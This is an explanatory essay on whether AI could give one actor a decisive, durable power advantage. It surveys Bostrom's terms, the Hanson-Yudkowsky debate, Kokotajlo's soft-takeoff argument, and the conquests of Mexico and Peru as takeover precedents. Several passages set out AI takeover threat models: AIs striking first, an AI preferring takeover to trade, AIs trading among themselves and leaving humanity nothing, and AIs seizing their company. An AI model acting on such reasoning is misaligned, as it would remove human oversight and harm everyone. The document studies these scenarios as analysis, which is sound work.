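# Whether AI could give a single actor a decisive and durable power advantage

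## What a decisive and durable advantage means

Some people think that whoever leads in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to turn that lead into power that nobody else can contest. Others, reasoning from how earlier technologies spread, expect the gains to leak to rivals, spread through trade and end up widely shared. The possible leaders include states and companies, small groups inside them, and AI systems themselves. Much of the vocabulary used in this dispute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and people disagree partly because they mean different things by "winning".

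### Domination and destruction

Bostrom's central term, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is *decisive strategic advantage*. An actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). How large an advantage this takes depends on the opposition. For example, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site.

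A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that an actor might use to build a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond people at nearly every mental task) whose subjects barely notice it from day to day. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another and enforce it. A singleton can therefore arise without conquest, and an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not create one.

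An actor that can destroy a rival does not necessarily have a decisive advantage over it. Suppose two countries each have a few dozen nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Either could destroy the other's cities, but neither could force the other to close a laboratory or hand over a province, because carrying out the threat would bring nuclear retaliation. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, writes that this kind of deterrence depends on leaders who are able and willing to strike back, weapons that survive to do it, and retaliation that hurts the attacker in a way it cares about. An advantage that leaves all three conditions in place is not decisive, however destructive the weapons are.

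*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses the term *major strategic advantage* for a lower bar than a decisive advantage. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which Sotala defines as ten million deaths or more. An actor could have one with no prospect of ruling anything. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Evidence that an AI could do enormous harm therefore does not by itself show that its owner could rule.

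Writers differ on whether the definition should include the will to use an advantage. Bostrom leaves it out. Pimpale would include it, and gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares an immune few. A terrorist group might find that acceptable, Pimpale argues, but a democracy would never use it, so it hardly counts as an advantage for the democracy. That is a fair point about policy, but for reading history it seems better to keep capacity and will separate, since a leader who could have dominated and chose not to is different from one who never could.

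A *durable advantage* is one that rivals cannot undo by imitation, investment, alliance or force on any timescale that matters to them. Neither of Bostrom's definitions sets a number of years. A thirty-year lead may be durable against a firm that goes bankrupt in that time, but not against a large state that can wait it out.

### From a lead to lasting rule

The strong claim about AI is that a head start in research could lead to a permanent world order. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects statements from people who hold something like this view and calls it the "dominance doctrine". In the paper's reconstruction, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage over followers compounds. The leader then uses its AI to design and run new military technology, disables its opponents with little loss to itself, and maintains an order that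 nobody can challenge. The argument has four steps and can fail at any of them: having a lead, converting it into wealth or force, using that against a coalition that resists, and keeping the advantage.

A lead is the gap between the actor ahead and the actor behind, measured in time or in capability. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his finding that in some historical examples the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. How large a capability gap such a lead produces depends on how fast progress is. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. This is why people pay attention to the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which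 AI improves AI and progress accelerates. If the rise in capability takes months or years, as Pimpale expects for systems like today's language models, several projects may advance at the same time without any being far ahead.

Conversion is easy to overlook. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because they might work for different owners with different aims. She regards this as the usual outcome for a new technology. A new weapon may also need large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments, and then an army has to integrate it with its other operations. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes what an AI can do from its deployment, meaning how much productive work it does across the economy, since a country could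 have the best AI in the world and use it rather little.

A leader who is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together, and the rivals have reason to resist while they can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a government that builds human-level AI first, meaning AI that can do about everything a capable person can. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold components that chipmaking depends on, and demand a copy of the trained model in exchange for backing down.

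Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging inside. It would also have no neighbours to put pressure on it, which was part of his worry about a bad singleton. When a state ruins its economy today, its neighbours may overtake it, take in its emigrants, sometimes invade it, and give its people something to compare it with. A leader that falls short of a singleton still has neighbours and must stay ahead of them. Forethought notes that even a country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and other countries would then catch up unless it had already taken something they could not copy, such as the sun's energy in space. Amadori and colleagues add that the winner of an AI race might not be stable internally.

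If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. But the chances of the later steps depend on the size of the lead, since those steps look much easier after a 64-fold lead than after a 1.4-fold one.

### The actors, and why relative gain counts

Different actors face different obstacles. A state has an army and a tax base, but it has to contend with other states. A bloc of states has more force, fewer outside adversaries and perhaps the whole supply chain for advanced chips, but it has to hold its members together. Forethought judges a company the least likely of the three to end up ruling, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. But Forethought also expects a company to find it easier than a country does to act as one and refuse sales that would help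 rivals.

A small group might get around the company's weakness by staging a coup in a state that already leads, then running the government with obedient AIs. Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, and a handful of people might control an AI that thousands helped build.

The AI itself might also be the actor. The dominance doctrine assumes that the builders keep control of what they build, and people who doubt that assumption expect the AI to end up with the power. An AI counts as one actor only if its copies pursue the same ends. It might act before it was sure of winning. Sotala describes two AIs, either of which could achieve domination with enough time to prepare. Each has reason to act early, even with poor odds, because the other may act first. Bostrom thought a superintelligence was more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage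 to form a singleton, because of the limits of human rulers.

Whoever the actor is, its power depends on how much it gains relative to others. Suppose the leader's economy grows from 100 to 300 while the follower's grows from 50 to 300. The leader has lost its lead even though its economy tripled. Now suppose the leader grows from 100 to 10,000 and the follower from 50 to 500. The follower's citizens might be delighted to be ten times richer, but its defence ministry would have strong reason for alarm, because its economy has fallen from half the size of the leader's to a twentieth.

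This also affects whether a leader should want to sell advanced AI abroad. Forethought argues that if the American government stopped its companies from doing so, American output would fall but the American share of future world output would rise. A government would therefore allow the sales if it wanted prosperity and block them if it wanted dominance.

International relations scholars have argued for decades over how much states care about gaining more than their rivals. Kenneth Waltz, quoted in Open University course material, held that even large gains for both sides will not bring states to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this fear impedes cooperation between two actors but finds that it matters much less when there are more. Robert Powell used a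 simple game-theoretic model to link concern about relative gains to the constraints states face. If he is right, this concern should be strongest where a richer rival could cheaply turn its wealth into force, which is the situation a decisive strategic advantage would create.

### Two expectations and four routes

Sytsma compares two expectations. In the first, AI transforms the economy but spreads as other technologies have. Rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, so early leads shrink, and the main uncertainty is how fast. In the second, a lead compounds, because better AI may help build still better AI faster, or because wide use may bring experience, as well as profits that pay for more hardware and still wider use. Sytsma calls a lead a *decisive economic advantage* once it has begun to compound in this way and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

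The *market argument* is the claim that competition, trade and diffusion spread the gains of a new technology among many actors. The economist Robin Hanson defended it in a 2008 debate, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a short version as a guest in Grace's notes. Christiano wrote that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He added in the discussion underneath that even then the team's output, ten trillion dollars on his figures, would be a modest fraction of the total.

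One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world, because it could overpower the part that matters, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a firm that suddenly grew rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise, so they disagree mainly about how likely such a jump is. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that gradual progress could produce the same result.

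Gains can reach other people by four routes, and what people receive depends on the route. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology itself, through copying, trade, spying, staff who change employers or independent discovery. It gives followers the means to compete.

Trade can also spread the benefits of a technology while the seller keeps the technology itself. Forethought imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories, with Germany supplying the labor, machines and materials. A single American company with a monopoly might keep most of the gain, but if several competed, the German firms might capture most of it. Trade can fairly easily spread the technology too, because a buyer can take a robot apart, and a customer who rents an AI can train another one on its output.

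A winner rewards its allies with *spoils*, which are wealth, offices or privileges. The *winning coalition* is the group of people whose support a ruler needs to take and hold power, and they can bargain for as long as the ruler needs them. AI could weaken their bargaining position. Grace lists AI solutions to the problem of loyalty among the things that might widen a leader's advantage, and a ruler who used machines as soldiers and clerks would owe spoils to fewer people.

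Redistribution covers taxes, transfers and promises to share profits. Forethought argues that a project that might grow into a world government should give other countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly because countries that fear its rule may otherwise steal the technology or attack. Even large payments may leave the recipient no better able to contest the leader, and they continue only while the payer is willing or someone can compel it to pay. The market argument could therefore be right about incomes but wrong about power if most of the gains spread through trade and redistribution and the leader blocks diffusion.

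Comparing a sixteenth-century conquest with a growth model or an AI company's release policy requires asking the same questions about each. How large was the lead, in years or as a multiple, and over whom? What made it shrink or grow? Who besides the leader got a share, and how? How long did the advantage last, and if it has not ended, what could end it?

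## The market argument in the 2008 Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to become more powerful than everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. ("Foom" is their word for the sudden jump.) Hanson put the chance that one hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that the risk was almost unprecedented, but disagreed about whether the gains would stay in one place.

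### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its plan relies on tools that help people improve other tools, as computers help engineers design better computer chips. When these feedback loops are short and strong, a set of tools can improve together very quickly, though such bursts usually run out. UberTool believes it has found an unusually good set. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements, using each generation of tools to build the next until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

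A single firm would have to meet several demanding conditions to gain a decisive advantage. It must make most of its improvements itself, without waiting for better materials or software from outside. It needs enough money to operate while selling almost nothing, and rivals must fail to copy it. Each round of improvement must also lead to another at least as large.

Yudkowsky described that last condition with a number from nuclear physics, *k*. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. His example of a low *k* was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and each later pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, the gains are 20, 4, 0.8 and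 so on percentage points, and their total never exceeds 25. In general, a first gain of *g* leads to a total gain of *g*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, and the total has no limit when *k* is 1 or more.

Hanson's real-life candidate for UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing computers. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, but he understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone, and he had skilled people working on tools for making tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even traveling forward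 in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have done it. A word processor makes typing easier, but most of writing happens in parts of the brain that the computer cannot improve, so an expected gain of 20 per cent might be 2 per cent. A small laboratory also gets nearly all its progress from other people. If it produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own research speeds it up by only half of one per cent. Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory competing with an outside world that had a thousand times as many brains. If a 50 per cent boost led to further gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, the laboratory would be about 1.7 times as productive, which is far too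 little to make up for the difference in size.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about Engelbart but drew different lessons from him. Hanson thought an AI project would face the same difficulties Engelbart had. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to do the research itself would avoid them, because it could improve the part of the process that Engelbart had to leave unchanged.

### Why a leader might sell

Hanson thinks people underrate how much they depend on trade. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he complained that futurists keep imagining space colonies, factories and research groups that supply nearly all their own needs. He pointed out that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, and that there is little interest in doing even that. He granted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but argued that small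 groups that trade do too and remain far ahead.

The argument became more specific when it turned to brain emulations, or "ems", software copies of human brains that Hanson had brought into the debate and expected to arrive before hand-written AI. Shulman replied that the first project able to run an em for less than a researcher's wage could staff itself with millions of copies and have them make ems even cheaper. Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. If an em costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $50, an owner who uses it for in-house research gives up $50 of rent, which is what a rival would pay for the same hour. Being good at making ems brings in wealth, but anyone else with wealth can pay for research too. Miller added that a rival with a worse design but good long-term prospects could borrow the money.

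This reasoning assumes that rivals can rent the ems, and Shulman thought they might not be able to. A project that alone knew the design would get a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else, and it would lose that advantage by selling the technology, because intellectual property rights are insecure. Even a firm that cared only about profit might therefore improve its product before selling it. Lenders would also worry that a borrower that had gone through an intelligence explosion could refuse to repay them.

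Shulman seems to have the stronger argument here. The two disagreed about whether the leader would put its best product on the market, and Hanson described what happens once it has. But Shulman also expected a government to take over any firm it found with such a technology, so the likely winner in his scenario is a state rather than a company.

### Four earlier changes in growth

Hanson also made a historical argument in *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), a few months before the debate. An *outside view* is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the details of the case itself. Hanson counts perhaps four occasions when a faster mode of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If another change follows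 the same pattern, the transition should take a few years at most, and output should then double every week to month. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

Early adopters gained from each change, but Hanson thinks they gained less each time. The brain innovations that made humans successful spread only as humans spread, whereas farming and industry also spread by imitation. On his account, Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe as a whole gained substantially on everyone else.

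He offers three possible reasons for the trend. First, information now passes more easily between groups, so a new idea can spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. Second, groups now depend on one another across larger areas, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its neighbours. Third, if a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of the time that output takes to double, and each doubling contains fewer generations than it used to, the first mover has fewer generations in which to pull ahead.

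The point about generations could easily reverse with AI, because software can copy itself much faster than people can raise a child. Hanson acknowledges that this reason is sensitive to generation times, and he puts more weight on the other two. A reader objected to one of those, writing that farming methods and industrial machines are hard to keep secret, but an AI's owner can keep the code on a server where nobody else can study it.

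Four cases are also not many, and Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half during the debate that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected that the people behind all the recent growth had the same kind of brain. If minds that run a million times faster take over the research, a trend produced by human engineers may not help much in predicting what happens next.

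The industrial case is also only partly reassuring. It suggests that one country would find it hard to leave its trading partners behind, but by Hanson's own account, a group of closely connected countries did leave everyone else behind.

### How much the winner wins

In a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson tried to say what decides the gap between winners and losers. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best, or than the average. If the gap is likely to be large, each firm has more reason to fear that this round will be its last. ("Friendliness" refers to whether the winner's aims are good for everyone else, which matters more if the winner gets everything.)

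Several of his fifteen factors make results vary more, such as when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins make future wins easier, and when competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares their products. Whoever arrives first gains a further advantage if something valuable is easy to seize and defend. As more competitors enter, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average grows.

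Hanson also expected larger gaps where a product's quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller ones where it depends on many small choices. This is close to the disagreement about Engelbart, since Hanson thought useful software was mostly a matter of small choices and Yudkowsky expected insights to play a larger role in AI. It also matters how much buyers care about quality, and whether they want the product everyone else uses, however good it is. If there are many niches, several competitors may survive by each suiting a different one.

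Competing firms that buy parts from each other share in each other's success. Leaks let followers copy the best design, and shared technical standards make the leaked information easier to understand. Legal barriers can prevent such sharing, and antitrust policy can stop a few firms from winning too much. Hanson thought information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry, partly because of shared standards, and he saw this as a good sign for the future.

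Cross-ownership can spread the winnings even when one firm wins outright. Suppose two rivals each own 40 per cent of the other. If one takes the whole market and earns $100 billion, the loser is still entitled to $40 billion. Hanson thought such firms would tolerate a more unequal contest because they mind losing less, but they would also share more information, which makes the contest more equal. Competitors who share values also mind losing less, since a victory by either serves both. But a shareholding in a rival is a legal claim, and Shulman's objection to loans applies to it too, because it is worth something only while somebody can make the winner pay.

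Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others. Competitors share more if each would be satisfied with part of the prize than if they are all racing to reach the same coveted goal first. They end up less unequal if they can make binding agreements to divide the proceeds. If a winner's descendants diverge, they may become competitors with one another. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs from using them.

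Of his additions, Yudkowsky cared most about "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and the advantage from past wins together explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AIs should gain more from past wins than human teams of toolmakers do.

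The list is useful, but its factors are unweighted, so two people could agree about every factor and still disagree about the result, which is roughly what happened.

### Takeovers that nobody shared

Yudkowsky thought that farming and industry were the wrong comparisons for an AI that rewrites itself. He preferred to start with the first molecule that copied itself. Some of its copies contained errors, a few of those errors produced molecules that copied themselves better, and all life came from the process that followed. The first replicator had nothing to trade with, because nothing else was searching for better designs. Hanson replied that he had no important disagreement with this history.

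Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees is more relevant to the question. He imagined a sceptic watching the first humans learn to speak. The sceptic knows that chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human genes and that, by the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. The sceptic therefore expects chimpanzees to join the new economy of ideas. But the trade does not happen, because nothing a chimpanzee can offer is worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

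Hanson answered that chimpanzees could not acquire the genes that made human brains better, whereas people can share innovations by imitating and talking to one another. He asked what would stop one AI's useful discoveries from soon spreading to other AIs in the same way.

One of Yudkowsky's answers was that AI programs are too different from one another to exchange what they know. In 2008 a programmer starting a new AI could sometimes get raw data from elsewhere, but would not buy ready-made knowledge, because each system represented the world in its own way. An AI could likewise change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI that ran on different code. It would therefore keep most of its improvements to itself, even if it had no wish to be secretive.

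Yudkowsky also thought that technologies become more dangerous the more of their own supply chain they contain. He guessed that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because it could not make more of them without a chain of chip factories. A machine that could build nearly anything from atoms, including copies of itself, would not have this limit. If it also ran researchers as software, its owner would have the factory and the laboratory in one place. At 10,000 times human speed, those researchers would do almost a year of work in 50 minutes, so a head start of less than an hour could be serious.

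Yudkowsky did not expect self-interest to make an AI trade with people if it could take over. He argued that if an AI with no concern for people could get 10 units of what it values by sharing its technology and 1,000 by taking over, it would take over. Hanson agreed that an AI would fight if it saw itself in a total war, but he did not accept that AI technology would put it in that situation.

Later developments have badly weakened the argument about incompatible programs. Developers now download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run, and build products on them. This is very close to the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky said did not exist. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a model it pays to use. Secrecy still matters, but whether rivals can build on a model now depends more on what its owner chooses to release than on any difficulty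 in using someone else's work.

Yudkowsky's point about people has held up better. A person can use an AI's work but cannot install the improvement that made the AI smarter. Yudkowsky thought that several AIs might therefore trade improvements and advance together, leaving humanity with nothing even if the market argument was right about the AIs.

### A head start when progress speeds up

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about very fast jumps. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo raised a similar worry without assuming such a jump. He assumed that AI would resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

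He began with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. He argued that if a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster, and that technology companies often have leads of that length. One reader doubted the comparison because a modern army sent back 30 years would lose the trade and supplies it depends on. Germany's army of 1939, for example, might soon have come to a halt in 1910.

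Kokotajlo then tried to show that a leader need not invent more than everyone else combined. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a year. Nine publish everything, and one publishes nothing. The secretive project can use 100 new ideas a year, its own ten and the 90 the others published, while each of the others can use 90. After ten years it has 1,000 ideas and each of the others has 900, though it made only a tenth of the discoveries.

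He thought such a project could survive for several years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He also did not expect faster research to make spying 10 or 100 times more effective, since the spies and the institutions they steal from would still be human.

Paul Christiano, whose picture of the future Kokotajlo had borrowed, objected to this in the comments. Companies let others use their inventions because they get paid, and they use the money to develop more. A project that refuses to sell will have less money than its competitors, and in a very fast-growing economy its backers may soon be poor compared with everyone else. Another commenter suggested that a project could avoid this problem by selling an AI's services while keeping its workings secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a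 secret project.

The main problem turned out to be one that none of these objections raised. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example above, the other nine projects need about 13 months to find another 100 ideas, but only about six weeks if everyone becomes ten times faster. The secretive project would still have all its ideas but would lose most of its lead in time. It would have to keep hoarding for another nine years at the new speed to regain a 13-month lead.

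The same mistake is easy to make with the arithmetic of doubling. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Both figures assume a six-month lead, but the lead may not stay that long as progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is 1.4 times as capable when public advances suddenly let everyone double every month. The leader is still 1.4 times as capable afterwards, and the follower now needs only two weeks to catch up to where the leader was.

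The factor of 64 holds only if the follower has to make the discoveries that speed up research itself, six months after the leader. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. Both accelerate the same way, so the distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks a great deal.

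Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He still thought the lead needed for domination gets shorter as progress speeds up. He also guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, so the two disagreed less about states than about companies. Kokotajlo, however, thought a company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company.

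### How much one organisation can keep

The dispute therefore comes down to how much of an improvement one organisation can keep to itself. This depends on how much of its progress the organisation produces itself, and on how long it can stop others from using the results.

Suppose a leader discovers a secret that makes its own research 50 per cent more productive, and keeps it while the rest of the world doubles its capability ten times. If the leader makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, as in Yudkowsky's account of Engelbart, it ends up about 3.5 per cent ahead. If it makes 30 per cent, it ends up 2.8 times as capable as the others, and if it makes all of its own progress, 32 times as capable. But if the secret leaks after one doubling, even a leader that makes all of its own progress is only 1.4 times as capable as the others when they get it.

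These figures leave out any further speed-up from the leader's growing capability, which would favour Yudkowsky, and the money and ideas that a secretive leader loses by not trading, which would favour Hanson. Still, someone who expects an AI project to resemble the 1 per cent case should mostly agree with Hanson, while one who expects AIs to do nearly all of a project's research should take Yudkowsky's worry seriously.

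Selling services complicates this, because a leader can trade heavily and still keep its method to itself. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that many software companies already sold products without the source code.

A leader also partly chooses how much to keep for itself, and that choice may depend on what it expects others to do. Hanson warned that people can turn almost any new technology into a "total tech war" by expecting one. If each side thinks the other will share nothing and try to win everything, each has reason to do the same. Yudkowsky agreed that expectations could matter this much where sharing would keep everyone roughly level, and he thought tiny self-copying machines were probably such a case. He did not think AI was, because even if every project shared everything it knew up to some date, one of them might make the next discovery and no longer need the others.

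## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about whether one project could out-produce everyone else, but a small force might also take over a much larger society without out-producing it. The best-known historical examples are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec empire in Mexico (1519–1521) and the Inca empire in Peru (from 1532). Kokotajlo brought them into the discussion of AI with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He is not a historian and referred readers to Wikipedia for details, though he later added that three long history books had confirmed his view.

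### How Cortés took Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés's presence there was illegal under Spanish law.

On his way inland, Cortés reached Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small republics with about 150,000 people. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* reports that the Aztecs had blockaded it but never subdued it. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about two weeks and lost to their cavalry and better weapons. Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes how the Tlaxcalan council then debated whether to keep fighting and decided to join Cortés against the Aztecs, giving him thousands of warriors as well as food, porters and guides.

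Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and governed through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large as his own to arrest him, Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it in a surprise attack and enlisted the survivors. But the people of the capital rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night in mid-1520 and lost many men.

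The conquest was probably easiest to stop while the survivors were sheltering in Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys asked the Tlaxcalans to change sides. According to a history in Mexico News Daily, Cortés would have been finished if they had agreed, and they may have refused because they hated the Aztecs and did not trust them to keep their word.

According to Kokotajlo's figures, by May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats for the lake around Tenochtitlan, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, while the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell that August. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took it. The Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1, but the two sides were roughly equal in size when Cortés's native allies are included.

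### How Pizarro took Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war, in which the emperor, Atahualpa, had only just defeated his brother. Pizarro got a meeting with Atahualpa by promising peace, gifts and useful information. He then ambushed the emperor's retinue and captured him, and the imperial troops nearby withdrew, perhaps because they feared for his life.

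Pizarro gave orders through his hostage for some months, then killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, also fought for the Spaniards. Nobody has a good count of these allies, but Kokotajlo believes they made up most of Pizarro's army, as the Tlaxcalans and others made up most of Cortés's.

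The Spaniards went on ruling through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco, and his followers gradually lost heart. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. Pizarro had captured the emperor in a single day, but Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years later.

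### Weapons, disease and experience

The Spaniards had steel, gunpowder and horses, which their opponents lacked, but Kokotajlo thinks their technical lead was modest. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk he gave after reading more history, he points out that their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. They also came close to being wiped out several times.

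Ships may have mattered more than guns. The boats on the lake helped Cortés attack an island city, and ocean-going ships let Spaniards reach Mexico, while the Aztecs had no way to retaliate against Spain. Spain could lose a few hundred men in a failed expedition and try again, so the Aztecs had to defeat every expedition.

Matthew Barnett, who commented on the AI Impacts essay, objected that Old World diseases were the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox spread through the Inca empire ahead of Pizarro and killed the emperor and his successor, so two of the emperor's surviving sons fought for the throne. In Mexico, it broke up the Aztec chain of command before the final siege. Barnett added that many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs or Incas, but Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to the same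 diseases.

Disease alone cannot explain who won in Mexico, since it killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. Even if it had killed nine people in ten, Cortés's original 500 men would still have faced several hundred thousand. Barnett's point is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". After further reading he withdrew this caveat, which he should probably have kept at least for Peru.

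Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor is experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Incas had never dealt with such people and apparently did not expect a guest to kidnap their emperor. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than the Spaniards did.

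### The empires' local enemies

Historians now give the Spaniards' allies much of the credit for the conquests. The best-known statement of this view is Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. A review in Publishers Weekly describes the conquest, on Restall's account, as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall also lists five factors behind the conquest, with disease first, according to a study guide from SuperSummary. He accepts that weapons mattered, but regards the belief that they explain everything as a new version of the myth of European superiority. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that earlier historians had already debunked most of the myths in the book. If so, Restall is probably not the only historian to emphasize the role of allies.

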